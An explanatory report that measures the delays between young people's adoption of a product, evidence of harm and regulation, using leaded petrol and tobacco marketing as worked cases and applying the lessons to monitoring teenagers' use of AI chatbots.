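# How long past technologies took to show measurable harm to young people, and what the delays imply for monitoring consumer AI

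## How to measure the delay between use, evidence and regulation

The delay between a new product's spread among young people and their protection from its harms includes the time researchers need to show that it does harm and the time governments need to bring in a binding rule. Leaded petrol, cigarette marketing, e-cigarettes, online games, loot boxes (random prizes that players pay for inside video games) and social media have all been through some of this sequence, though scientists still dispute how much harm several of them do, or whether they do any. "Young people" means people under 18 throughout. Studies of 18- to 24-year-olds appear only where there is no better evidence on the younger group.

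Measuring this delay has become pressing because of consumer AI, meaning AI products that the public uses directly, and especially chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork* reports that the share of American 13- to 17-year-olds who had used it for schoolwork rose from 13 percent in 2023 to 26 percent in 2024. By autumn 2025, 64 percent of the 1,458 teenagers in a later Pew survey had used a chatbot, and more than a quarter used one daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. In the UK, 81 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot in the previous six months, against 64 percent of adults, according to *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, a report by the trade news service Telecompaper on findings that the communications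 regulator Ofcom published in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Research on the effects has moved more slowly. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a synthesis of work on chatbots with humanlike manners, describes the evidence on adolescents as growing but uneven.

In *Late lessons from early warnings*, Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) dated hazards in other fields this way. They asked specialists on asbestos, radiation, fisheries and other hazards to find the first warning in each case and trace what people did with it. According to *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency chapter that draws the cases together, the gap between warning and effective action was years or decades in many cases and more than a century in some.

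Figures for delays are easy to misread unless their start and end points are defined. Medical researchers often repeat that new findings take 17 years to reach patients. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) found in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* that three separate teams had arrived at that figure by measuring different stretches of the process.

### Six dates and two lags

Six dates are enough to describe most product histories.

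- The *adoption date* is the first year in which about half of an age group used the product or had contact with it. Where nobody counted, the nearest available substitute has to do, with a note of what it is.
- The *warning date* is when a qualified person or body first publicly named the specific hazard.
- The *evidence date* is when an independent study of young people first linked exposure to harm, using a comparison group and adjusting for other causes. Exposure is the amount of contact a person has with the product, such as lead in the blood or hours of use. A second evidence date marks the first study designed to show cause.
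- The *acceptance date* is when an official scientific body first concluded that the product causes the harm.
- The *rule date* is when the first binding rule aimed at the harm took effect.
- The *effect date* is when young people's exposure, or the harm itself, measurably fell.

The evidence lag is the number of years from adoption to evidence. The response lag is the number of years from evidence to rule, and it is negative if the rule came before the evidence. The evidence lag can also be negative, because researchers may study early users before the product has reached half of an age group.

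Measuring the two lags separately matters because one can change without the other. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers medicines that companies or regulators took off the market. The median time was 8 years from launch to the first published report of an adverse reaction, and 6 years from that report to the first withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 and 3 years. However, drugs with quicker first reports were not withdrawn more quickly after those reports. The study's first interval is closer to the time from launch to warning than to the evidence lag defined above, because it starts at launch and a single patient's case can count as the first report.

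An evidence date marks only the first credible link to harm, which later and better studies may weaken or overturn. The first published result may also lean towards harm, because studies that find an effect may be published sooner. Morris and colleagues cite an analysis of passive-smoking research in which studies that found a health effect took about three years from funding to publication, compared with five to seven years for studies that found none.

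A blank evidence date is just as easy to misuse, because it can be mistaken for a sign of safety. British officials identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and the government cited the lack of evidence for some routes of transmission as reassurance. The European Environment Agency recounts that research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves did not begin until 1989. That research eventually showed that they did.

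### An invented example

Suppose a company launches Drowse, an earpiece that reads stories to teenagers as they fall asleep. The product and all its figures here are invented. Half of teenagers have tried it by year 3 after launch, and half use it every week by year 5. In year 2, a sleep doctor warns that the stories keep children awake. In year 4, researchers report that users sleep less than non-users, but they don't account for the possibility that bad sleepers buy more earpieces. In year 6, another team makes the same comparison, adjusting for earlier sleep problems, family income and phone use. In year 11, a further team publishes a study designed to test whether Drowse causes the sleep loss. A national academy accepts that it does in year 13, a ban on stories after 11 p.m. for under-18s takes effect in year 14, and teenagers' sleep measurably recovers in year 16.

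By the definitions above, the evidence lag is 3 years (year 3 to year 6) and the response lag is 8 (year 6 to year 14). Other reasonable choices give very different evidence lags:

| Count starts when | Raw comparison is enough (year 4) | Adjusted comparison required (year 6) | Design that shows cause required (year 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drowse launches (year 0) | 4 years | 6 years | 11 years |
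| Half have ever tried it (year 3) | 1 year | 3 years | 8 years |
| Half use it weekly (year 5) | −1 year | 1 year | 6 years |

The history is the same in all nine cells. Raising the standard of proof from the adjusted comparison to the causal study cuts the response lag from 8 years to 3, but adds those five years to the delay between use and evidence. Someone could therefore choose the strict standard to blame slow science or the loose one to blame slow government, so each case needs both evidence dates.

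For real products, too, the adoption date depends on which kind of use is counted. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (October 2026) reported that 77 percent of American teenagers had used AI in their free time at least once, and 47 percent did so weekly. The share who had ever used it passed half some time ago, while weekly use has only just come near that mark. The purpose of use matters even more. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 54 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but 16 percent had used them for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Adoption has therefore happened for schoolwork, but there is no adoption date yet for measuring harm from emotional reliance, and there may never be one.

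The standard of proof is also a choice, and it affects who bears the consequences of a mistake. The European Environment Agency's chapter lists several standards, including "scientifically based suspicion" and "beyond reasonable doubt", and notes that each distributes costs and benefits differently. *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) proposes that policymakers set the standard openly and case by case. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, less evidence would be needed to start testing remedies when a company obstructs independent research.

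### Four kinds of study and how long they take

A cross-sectional survey puts the same questions to many people once, so it is quick. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed teenagers between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and published the results on their uses of AI the following February. A survey can show how many people use a product and whether users differ from non-users, but not what causes the difference. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the way children use chatbots is tied to their mental health, and that most turn to them for homework and when stressed, lonely or anxious. The chatbots may affect the children's mood, unhappy children may use chatbots differently, or trouble at home could cause both the unhappiness and the use.

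In a cohort study, researchers measure the same children repeatedly, so they can check whether heavy use came before or after low mood. They can also adjust for each child's starting point, but not for causes they didn't measure. A cohort study takes at least as long as the harm takes to develop, plus time for recruitment and analysis, which usually means several years. It also works best with baseline measurements from before the product spread, which researchers can't collect afterwards.

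In a natural experiment, chance or an outside decision determines who is exposed, not the user. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004, and the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the staggered opening to estimate Facebook's effect on the mental health of students, most of whom were over 18. Such a design comes much closer to showing cause than a survey does, provided that the timing was not related to the students' mental health for other reasons. But researchers have to wait for a suitable event and then notice it. Braghieri and colleagues published their study in 2022, some 18 years after Facebook's launch.

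In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to use the product, give it up or carry on as before. Random assignment balances all other causes on average, including unknown ones. The treatment in social media trials typically lasts one to three weeks, but completing and publishing a trial takes far longer. In a table by Morris and colleagues, the median time from registration to publication for American AIDS trials of 1986 to 1996 was 5.5 years. Software can change completely in that time. Matias, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says research on a digital product may be out of date before it is finished.

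### Why sound studies of one product can disagree

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that a trial that finds little effect does not necessarily refute a survey that finds harm, because the two studies estimate different things. For example, a survey might link heavy use of a social network to depression, while a trial in which volunteers give the network up for three weeks finds hardly any change in their mood.

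The effect of stopping a technology can differ from the effect of starting it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine a trial in which long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, stop for a week. Their French would barely suffer, but that would not show that the app had taught them nothing. Hysteresis is the general term for cases where removing a cause does not restore the earlier state. A recent field experiment on the social network X fits this pattern. Switching from a chronological feed to the one chosen by X's algorithm affected people's political attitudes, but switching in the other direction showed no effect. Felton (2026) notes in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* that the fear is about children who join and stay for years, whereas trials mostly recruit existing users, usually adults, and ask them to cut down or quit.

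Short trials can even make a harmful product look beneficial. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial of quitting would suggest that smoking calms people and keeps their weight down.

Studies of individual users can miss effects that spread through other people. A teenager who leaves a social network still has friends on it, still hears what happened there and may miss invitations sent on it. Felton calls one person's leaving a local intervention, and contrasts it with the global one that parents worry about, in which nearly a whole generation joins. The effects of the two can differ greatly. In a Facebook experiment on voter turnout that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, a message to users produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the users' friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four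 fifths of the total.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect these problems to usually push trial results towards zero, though they accept that some trials overestimate. A null trial should therefore not be read as proof of safety, but this bias is not itself evidence of harm. Felton, who defends much the same position, explicitly declines to fully endorse the view that social media caused the decline in American teenagers' mental health. Observational studies can also mislead, because a product may arrive first in places that already differ from others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose comparing studies that rest on different assumptions, and randomising whole groups of connected people, such as online communities, instead of individuals. Group trials are expensive and need many groups to keep chance from dominating the result.

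It is unclear how far this applies to chatbots. Conversations with a chatbot are mostly private, so what friends do should have less effect on a teenager who abstains. But if teachers redesign homework because everybody else has a chatbot, the abstainer is affected too, and Felton names widespread access to generative AI as a subject for group trials. The problem of joining and quitting applies fully to chatbots, and it gets worse as teenagers who have never used one become harder to find.

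### Fast and slow harm, rare and widespread harm

Some harms, such as poisoning, follow use within minutes or days, while others build up over years. According to the European Environment Agency's chapter, people recognised the acute effects of benzene, asbestos, sulphur dioxide and several other hazards first, sometimes decades before the chronic ones. But there was no acute warning of mad cow disease or of the damage that some chemicals did to the ozone layer. Harremoës and colleagues describe how, by the time the first cancers from asbestos appear, past exposure will cause decades of further cases that no rule can prevent.

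Slimming drugs withdrawn from the market show a similar contrast. The median time from launch to the first report was 5.5 years where the problem was heart damage and 15 years where it was drug abuse, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. The drugs also differed in how they acted on the brain, so the kind of harm may not explain the whole gap.

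How many people are harmed, and how badly, matters as much as speed. If Drowse sent 50 in every million users to hospital, doctors might well notice, but a survey of 1,500 teenagers would most likely include none of the 50. If it instead shortened every user's sleep by six minutes a night, doctors would see nothing unusual, and only a large study with a good comparison group could detect the change. Case reports suit rare and severe harm but are nearly useless for detecting a small change in everyone. They were the best evidence available for 330 of the 462 withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues examined.

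The two kinds of evidence can also suggest different conclusions about the same product. Orben and Matias begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner attributed her death to depression and the negative effects of online content, while scientists were still debating whether online technologies harm young people. A product can severely harm a few people even if its average effect is near zero, so one such death reveals little about the average.

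Harm is hardest to detect when it develops slowly and is spread thinly across a whole population, because no individual case stands out and there are few unexposed people to compare against. Leaded petrol harmed children in this way.

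## Leaded petrol, 1923 to 2021

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid additive that stops petrol from igniting too early in an engine, a fault known as knock. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) dates its discovery by General Motors researchers to December 1921 and its first sale to American motorists to February 1923. A penny's worth treated a gallon. Cars released the lead as fine dust, which people breathed in and small children also swallowed from dirty hands, so even children who never rode in a car could take in lead.

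In 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets (Needleman and Gee, *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*). The surgeon general, who headed the service, asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger. Thomas Midgley, who ran the company's research on the additive, replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

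In October 1924 workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and 35 more became severely ill. Other workers had already died at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. Published estimates of the total deaths at the three sites range from about a dozen to nearly twenty. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the sale of leaded petrol. The US Bureau of Mines then published animal tests and described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the tests and controlled the release of the results. Alice Hamilton, the leading American authority on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had ventilated the cages and let no lead dust collect in them.

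The surgeon general called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925 (Needleman and Gee give 24 May). That year Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors, warned that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Needleman and Gee write that he said this at the conference, but *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* attributes the words to a speech he gave a month earlier, which the *New York Times* covered.

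Henderson had also made a more dramatic prediction, telling newspapers in 1924 that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could drive passers-by mad. No such case came to light, which helped the additive's defenders. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health, a paid consultant to the additive's manufacturer, told the conference that 27 months of public use should have been long enough to reveal any poisonings. That is a reasonable test for harm that appears within weeks, but it could not detect the slow harm Henderson had described.

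The manufacturer was the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont had set up in 1924. It suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 garage and filling-station attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers, but no children. It also relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. One member used that result to estimate the lead in street air, but independent measurements in the 1960s were far higher.

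In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, but added that wider use and longer exposure might change that conclusion and that research must continue. The Public Health Service never carried out the long-term studies the committee had urged. The Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, which Ethyl accepted, and no regulation followed. By 1937 at least 70 percent of American petrol contained lead, and Ethyl claimed 90 percent in its advertising.

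### Why evidence took forty years

For four decades the companies that sold the lead additive paid for nearly all the research on it. Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors gave $130,000 to open a laboratory in Cincinnati under Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who was also Ethyl's medical director. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, report that the industry could restrict what its researchers published, and that the great majority of studies before the early 1970s favoured the industry. The industry's control of the funding is not in doubt, but most of this history comes from people on one side of the dispute. Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first American health rule on leaded petrol, Needleman is a central figure in the later research, and Kovarik is a critic of the industry.

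Kehoe's studies had no unexposed comparison group. He compared workers who handled the additive with men who did other jobs in the same plant, whom he called unexposed. When he found lead in the second group's excreta too, he concluded that lead was naturally present in everyone and could not be very harmful. After critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the food, the utensils and the villagers' excreta, and took this as confirmation.

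A study will understate the harm from lead if its comparison group was also exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that every 5 units of lead in the blood lower a child's IQ by one point. City children with 20 units have lost 4 points, and village children with 15 units have lost 3. A researcher who treats the village children as unexposed will report a loss of one point, a quarter of the city children's true loss. If both groups have 20 units, the researcher will report no harm. By mid-century the whole population had some lead in its blood, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.

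Kehoe also looked for the wrong kind of harm. His experiments on human volunteers put the threshold for symptoms doctors would notice at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and he held that lower exposure was harmless. Doctors used those figures to diagnose lead poisoning for decades. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia University, had objected in 1925 that counting deaths would miss people with lasting mental disabilities. In 1943, Byers and Lord described children who had recovered from lead poisoning but still did badly at school and could not concentrate (Rice, 1990, in *The Health Effects of Environmental Lead Exposure*). However, most children with severe poisoning had swallowed lead paint, which drew attention away from petrol. Bellinger and Bellinger point out that disease without symptoms was still a new idea, and that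 the known victims came mostly from poor families, whom many people blamed for the problem.

A lack of funding probably explains most of the forty-year delay. In 1970, significant federal money for studying lead in children became available for the first time since 1925, and the decisive study appeared nine years later. Better methods of measuring lead also helped, so earlier funding would not have eliminated the whole delay.

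### Clair Patterson and the meaning of "normal"

Clair Patterson of the California Institute of Technology challenged Kehoe after working on the age of the Earth, which he calculated from the ratio of uranium to lead in meteorites. His samples kept picking up lead from the laboratory air, the water, his clothes and his own hair. To get a true reading, he developed unusually strict controls against contamination, which let him see that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural background.

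In a medical journal in 1965, Patterson argued that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. According to Needleman and Gee, he estimated that human bodies held some 600 times as much lead as those of preindustrial people. He proposed that scientists call modern levels "typical" instead of "normal", and keep "natural" for levels from before human pollution. This distinction undermined Kehoe's argument that lead was natural because everyone had it, and that modern levels were therefore harmless. It also meant that the Mexican farmers had never been an unexposed group.

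Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson then lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university pressed for his dismissal. His later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported the paper's findings.

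Patterson suspected widespread damage, but he had measured only exposure, not its effects on children. He and Kehoe testified a week apart at Senate hearings in 1966. At the same hearings, the surgeon general named children and pregnant women as especially vulnerable but could cite only "some studies" that suggested a link between lead and learning disability.

### A rule ahead of the strongest evidence

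In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". That year General Motors announced that it would fit new cars with catalytic converters, which use platinum to clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins the platinum, so the EPA had reason to restrict lead to protect converters as well as public health, and it wrote two rules.

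The first rule, in January 1973, required petrol stations to offer lead-free petrol for cars with catalytic converters. It was meant to protect the converters, so it does not count as a rule aimed at the harm. The second, at the end of 1973, was meant to protect health. It required refiners to cut the lead in all their petrol, in steps over five years, to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. At the time, some leaded petrol contained up to 4 grams per gallon.

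The evidence behind the health rule was thin. No one had yet convincingly shown that ordinary amounts of lead lowered children's intelligence. Kenneth Bridbord and David Hanson were in their first years at the agency, and Hanson had trouble finding scientists who would support the proposal in public. The first version, in February 1972, relied on changes in blood chemistry at blood lead levels above 40 micrograms per decilitre, and on an equation linking lead in air to lead in blood. After the industry attacked the equation, the agency dropped it because it left out dust and other sources of lead. The agency based its revised case on total exposure and cited new findings that lead was highest near roads, both in dirt and in the dust that children swallowed.

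The industry sued, and a panel of judges struck the rule down in December 1974. The full D.C. Circuit reinstated it by five votes to four on 19 March 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies had argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm from petrol lead alone. The majority rejected both parts of this argument. They reasoned that to endanger someone is to threaten harm, so a regulator may act on a "significant risk" before anyone is injured. They also held that lead in the blood does the same damage whatever its source, which makes the separate effect of petrol almost impossible to isolate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June.

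The companies' standard would have delayed the rule by years at least. Proof of subtle harm to children from ordinary exposure came in 1979, and even then researchers measured lead from all sources together. Four judges dissented, so the decision to act on risk passed by a single vote. Kovarik adds that the lawyers in the case knew nothing of the 1920s dispute. The majority opinion describes awareness of such dangers as recent, although Henderson had given his warning half a century earlier.

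Converters would have removed lead from petrol eventually, as drivers replaced their cars, and Needleman and Gee comment bitterly that "poisoning a technology was more important than poisoning people". But the change was slow, and about 90 percent of American petrol still contained lead in 1976, although most cars of the 1975 and 1976 model years had converters. Bridbord and Hanson credit the health rule with speeding up the decline, guarding against any new engine that could run on leaded petrol, and giving countries with few converter-equipped cars a reason to act. Both rules contributed to the fall in lead after 1976, but the national figures do not show how much each contributed.

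### What milk teeth showed

Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician, needed a record of the lead that children had absorbed years earlier. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure. Bone stores lead, but nobody could justify cutting bone samples from healthy children. Milk teeth also store lead, and they fall out naturally. Between 1975 and 1978, his team recruited pupils in the first two years of school in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, and teachers collected the teeth, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog.

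In *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979), Needleman and colleagues compared 58 children with high levels of lead in the dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, with 100 children with low levels. The high-lead group scored significantly lower on a standard intelligence test, including its verbal parts, and on measures of attention and understanding speech. None of the 39 other variables they examined explained the differences. Teachers had also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the team analysed, and problems became more frequent as lead rose. Needleman and Gee later put the IQ gap at 5 points.

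A loss of 5 IQ points, which industry representatives dismissed as small, has a large effect at the extremes of a whole population, though it may be small for one child. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a 5-point fall in every child's score raises the share with severe difficulties (below 70) from about 2.3 percent to about 4.8 percent. It also cuts the share who are exceptionally able (above 130) from 2.3 percent to 1 percent.

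The 1979 study is a better choice for the first evidence of harm than *Neuropsychological dysfunction in children with chronic low-level lead absorption*, published in 1975. The earlier study compared children exposed to lead from a smelter. Those with more lead in their blood averaged 95 on the non-verbal part of an IQ test, against 103 for the others. However, their verbal and overall IQ did not differ, and the comparison children averaged 27 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The children in the 1979 study had no obvious poisoning and, according to Rice, were middle-class and had no contact with lead paint. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* also dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss from relatively low exposure to 1979. Neither the 1975 nor the 1979 study isolated the effect of petrol, so the link between petrol and lead in the blood needed its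 own evidence.

Needleman later faced an allegation of scientific misconduct, which The Pump Handle calls "trumped-up", and his university did not defend him. The scientific question was whether other teams could repeat the finding, and most did. Rice lists studies from Britain, Germany, Greece, Denmark and New Zealand, though some researchers found no link. In Edinburgh, test scores fell steadily as blood lead rose from about 5 to 25 micrograms per decilitre, with no sign of a safe level.

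From 1986, researchers began to publish results from stronger studies, which had recruited mothers before they gave birth. In one, infants with high lead in their umbilical cord blood scored 4 to 7 points lower on a test of mental development than infants with low levels. Rice points out that in two of the three studies then under way, children's scores at age two were associated with their lead exposure before birth but not after it. A survey that measured only the toddlers' current blood lead would have found no link and might have wrongly reassured people.

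### Lead falls in petrol and in blood

A federal health survey happened to be measuring Americans' blood lead as the new rules took effect. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in petrol production fell by 50 percent, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

Other evidence supports the connection between falling lead in petrol and falling lead in blood. The trend held after analysts allowed for age, sex, race, income, region and season, and changes in paint or diet were unlikely explanations. *Relation of pediatric blood lead levels to lead in gasoline* (Billick, Curran and Shier, 1980) used children's test results from New York City for 1970 to 1976 and found that blood lead followed the amount of lead in petrol sold, in every age and ethnic group. Between 1975 and 1984, lead use in petrol fell by 73 percent and lead in the air by 71 percent, and the EPA concluded in 1986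 that the relationship was causal.

Not all children benefited equally. The CDC, the US public health agency, found lead toxicity in 26,500 of the 502,900 children reported as screened in 1980, and noted that old paint and contaminated soil remained. But between 1976–1980 and 1999–2002, the share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98 percent.

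### The damage, looking back

Researchers kept finding harm at lower levels of lead in children's blood. In the 1960s, American health officials considered a child's blood lead elevated at 60 micrograms per decilitre, and in the 1970s they lowered that cutoff to 40 and then 30. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* summarises the later work, including a pooled analysis of seven studies that followed 1,333 children. The analysis found intellectual deficits even in children whose blood lead had never exceeded 7.5 micrograms, and no threshold below which lead was safe.

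The D.C. Circuit cited a 1972 finding that everyone carried 10 to 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, which is roughly the same number per decilitre. By the modern evidence, the typical American child of the early 1970s had enough lead in their blood to lose some measurable ability, as did most of the children earlier researchers had used for comparison. Petrol was not the only source of lead, so it did not cause all of that loss.

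The effects also lasted. When Needleman's colleagues followed up the children from the tooth study as teenagers, those with high lead at age five or six were, according to Rice, about five times as likely to have repeated a school year. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a 2022 review, concludes that leaded petrol reduced the intelligence and disturbed the behaviour of millions of children, and caused early deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults.

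### New Zealand and the last pumps

New Zealand's government had access to the American evidence but took more than two decades to act fully. In 1974, when an official advisory council called for a reduction, the country's petrol had the highest lead content in the world. In 1981 another advisory board recommended removing lead as soon as practicable on health grounds. The energy ministry, backed by the additive's supplier, wanted a national survey of blood lead first. When an opposition member of parliament proposed a law on unleaded petrol in 1982, government members accused him of "emotional bandwaggoning" and praised the purity of the country's air.

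New Zealand's new government announced unleaded petrol in 1984, and the phase-down of lead began in 1986, according to Wilson and Horrocks (2008). Two local studies that had followed children for years reported in 1988. One linked blood lead to behaviour problems, and the other linked lead in teeth to poorer results on every measure of school performance. The studies seem to have made little difference to policy, and the sale of leaded petrol ended only eight years later, on 30 September 1996. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* attributes the slow phase-out to lobbying by the supplier, a lack of specialist staff in government, and responsibility spread across several departments. It adds that choices made when the country's only oil refinery expanded in the 1980s had limited how much unleaded petrol it could produce.

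Other countries phased out leaded petrol at very different speeds. Japan began selling unleaded petrol in 1972, and by 1981 less than 3 percent of the petrol sold there contained lead. Britain banned leaded petrol from 1999. Algeria, the last country to sell it for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021, The Conversation reports. Lead does not break down, and air samples taken in London between 2014 and 2018 still contained lead from soil and road dust.

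### The six dates and two lags

The American record, in order of year, runs as follows.

| Date | Year | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1925 | Henderson publicly describes a slow poisoning of the population. Clark had warned officials in 1922. |
| Adoption | 1937 | At least 70 percent of petrol contains lead. This stands in for the share of children exposed, which nobody measured. |
| Rule | 1973 | The EPA issues the first national health rule, which the courts uphold in 1976. |
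| Acceptance | 1977 | The EPA concludes that lead in air and dust is a significant source of exposure, and that lead can damage the brain without acute symptoms. |
| Evidence | 1979 | Needleman and colleagues publish the tooth study. Studies that follow children from before birth, the nearest thing to a design that shows cause, report from 1986. |
| Effect | 1980 | Average blood lead is 37 percent below its 1976 level. |

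The adoption date could be a few years too late, because the 1937 figure was already well above half. The rule date excludes the local bans of the 1920s, which did not stop leaded petrol from taking over the market.

The evidence lag is therefore at least 42 years, from 1937 to 1979. The response lag is minus 6 years, because the rule came before the study. If the 1975 smelter study counts as the first evidence, the lags become 38 and minus 2 years. Despite the negative response lag, the government was not quick, since the rule came 36 years after leaded petrol had taken over the American market and 48 years after Henderson's warning.

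## Tobacco marketing to young people

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from the start of 1971, ten years before a team of economists published one of the first careful studies of how that advertising affected teenagers. As with leaded petrol, the rule came before good evidence on young people, but by 1971 cigarettes were already known to be dangerous.

Cigarettes rose from 2 percent of tobacco sales in 1900 to more than 80 percent by 1950, according to *The 500-year Cultural & Economic Trajectory of Tobacco*. In 1950, Wynder and Graham in the United States and Doll and Hill in Britain reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. In 1964 the surgeon general published the first official American report on smoking and health, which concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men.

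None of this explained why people took up smoking. Most start young. In a 1991 survey cited in the Institute of Medicine's *Growing up Tobacco Free* (1994), 89 percent of people in their thirties who had ever smoked daily had tried their first cigarette by age 18. The harm to look for from marketing is therefore young people starting to smoke. The evidence on that built up separately and more slowly. The U.S. Surgeon General (1994) had published 22 reports on smoking before one focused on young people.

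### Dating an effect from people's memories

Doctors worried about child smokers well before they worried about advertisements. *The Tobacco Habit among the Young*, an 1897 journal article, describes boys of seven or eight smoking in the East End of London and blames cheap cigarettes, sold at five for two cents. Some parts of the United States and Germany had already forbidden under-18s to smoke. Manufacturers also used low prices to sell cigarettes. James Buchanan Duke, whose American Tobacco Company came to dominate the market, used machines to make cigarettes cheaply and put picture cards in the packs.

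Nobody recorded at the time how many children started smoking because of tobacco marketing, so researchers later estimated the number from adults' memories. Pierce summarises this research in *Advertising and Promotion*, including a 1995 historical analysis by Pierce and Gilpin that covered 1890 to 1977. The research concluded that the major campaigns of the first half of the twentieth century succeeded partly by persuading 14- to 17-year-olds to start smoking.

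Pierce, Lee and Gilpin (1994), in *Smoking initiation by adolescent girls, 1944 through 1988*, used the same kind of data for a later period. They combined six national health surveys from 1970 to 1988, with 102,626 respondents, and used the age at which each smoker remembered starting. A woman of 36 who said in 1988 that she had started at 15 counts as a girl who had not yet started from 1962, when she was 10, until she becomes a new smoker in 1967. To use invented figures, if 2,000 respondents were 15 and had not yet smoked when 1967 began, and 80 of them started that year, the starting rate for 15-year-old girls was 4 percent. Repeating this for each age and year gives estimates of past starting rates that no one recorded at the time.

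In 1967 tobacco companies launched cigarette brands for women. At about that time, the rate at which girls under 18 started smoking rose abruptly, most steeply among those who never went to college. It peaked around 1973, as did sales of the new brands. Among women aged 18 to 20 the rate had been falling since the early 1960s, and among boys under 16 it hardly changed. If attitudes to women's smoking had simply relaxed, the rate should have risen among women aged 18 to 20 too.

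However, memories are weak evidence. People forget when they started smoking or round the age to a convenient number, which blurs the timing. The researchers also smoothed the yearly rates. Because smokers die younger, they are under-represented among the oldest respondents, and this bias grows the further back a reconstruction goes. The surveys did not record which advertisements girls had seen. The Institute of Medicine notes that girls began to take up smoking earlier between 1955 and 1966, before the women's brands existed.

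Surveys from the time support the main finding. *The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) reports that the share of 12- to 18-year-old girls who smoked regularly rose from 8.4 percent in 1968 to 15.3 percent in 1974, while the boys' share rose from 14.7 to 15.8 percent. The rise among girls was therefore visible by the mid-1970s, but Pierce, Lee and Gilpin did not match it to the campaigns until two decades later.

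### Television

Lewit and fellow economists published a study of television and teenage smoking ten years after the broadcast ban. They used a government health survey from 1966 to 1970 that had asked 12- to 17-year-olds about smoking without their parents present. They adjusted for family income, parents' schooling, cigarette prices and other factors, but had no data on whether the parents smoked. Teenagers were 11 percent more likely to smoke for every ten extra hours of television they watched a week, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012). Television was then the main medium for cigarette advertising, but teenagers who watch a lot of it may differ from others in ways that also make them more likely to smoke.

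The spread of television in the United States provided a natural experiment that can deal with that objection. American regulators stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952, so some cities got television years after others for reasons unrelated to smoking. In *Was Television Responsible for a New Generation of Smokers?*, Thomas (2019) compared people of the same age in cities that got television early and late. Thomas estimates that television raised the share of smokers in the population by 5 to 15 percentage points and added about 11 million smokers between 1946 and 1970. The effect was largest among people aged 16 to 21.

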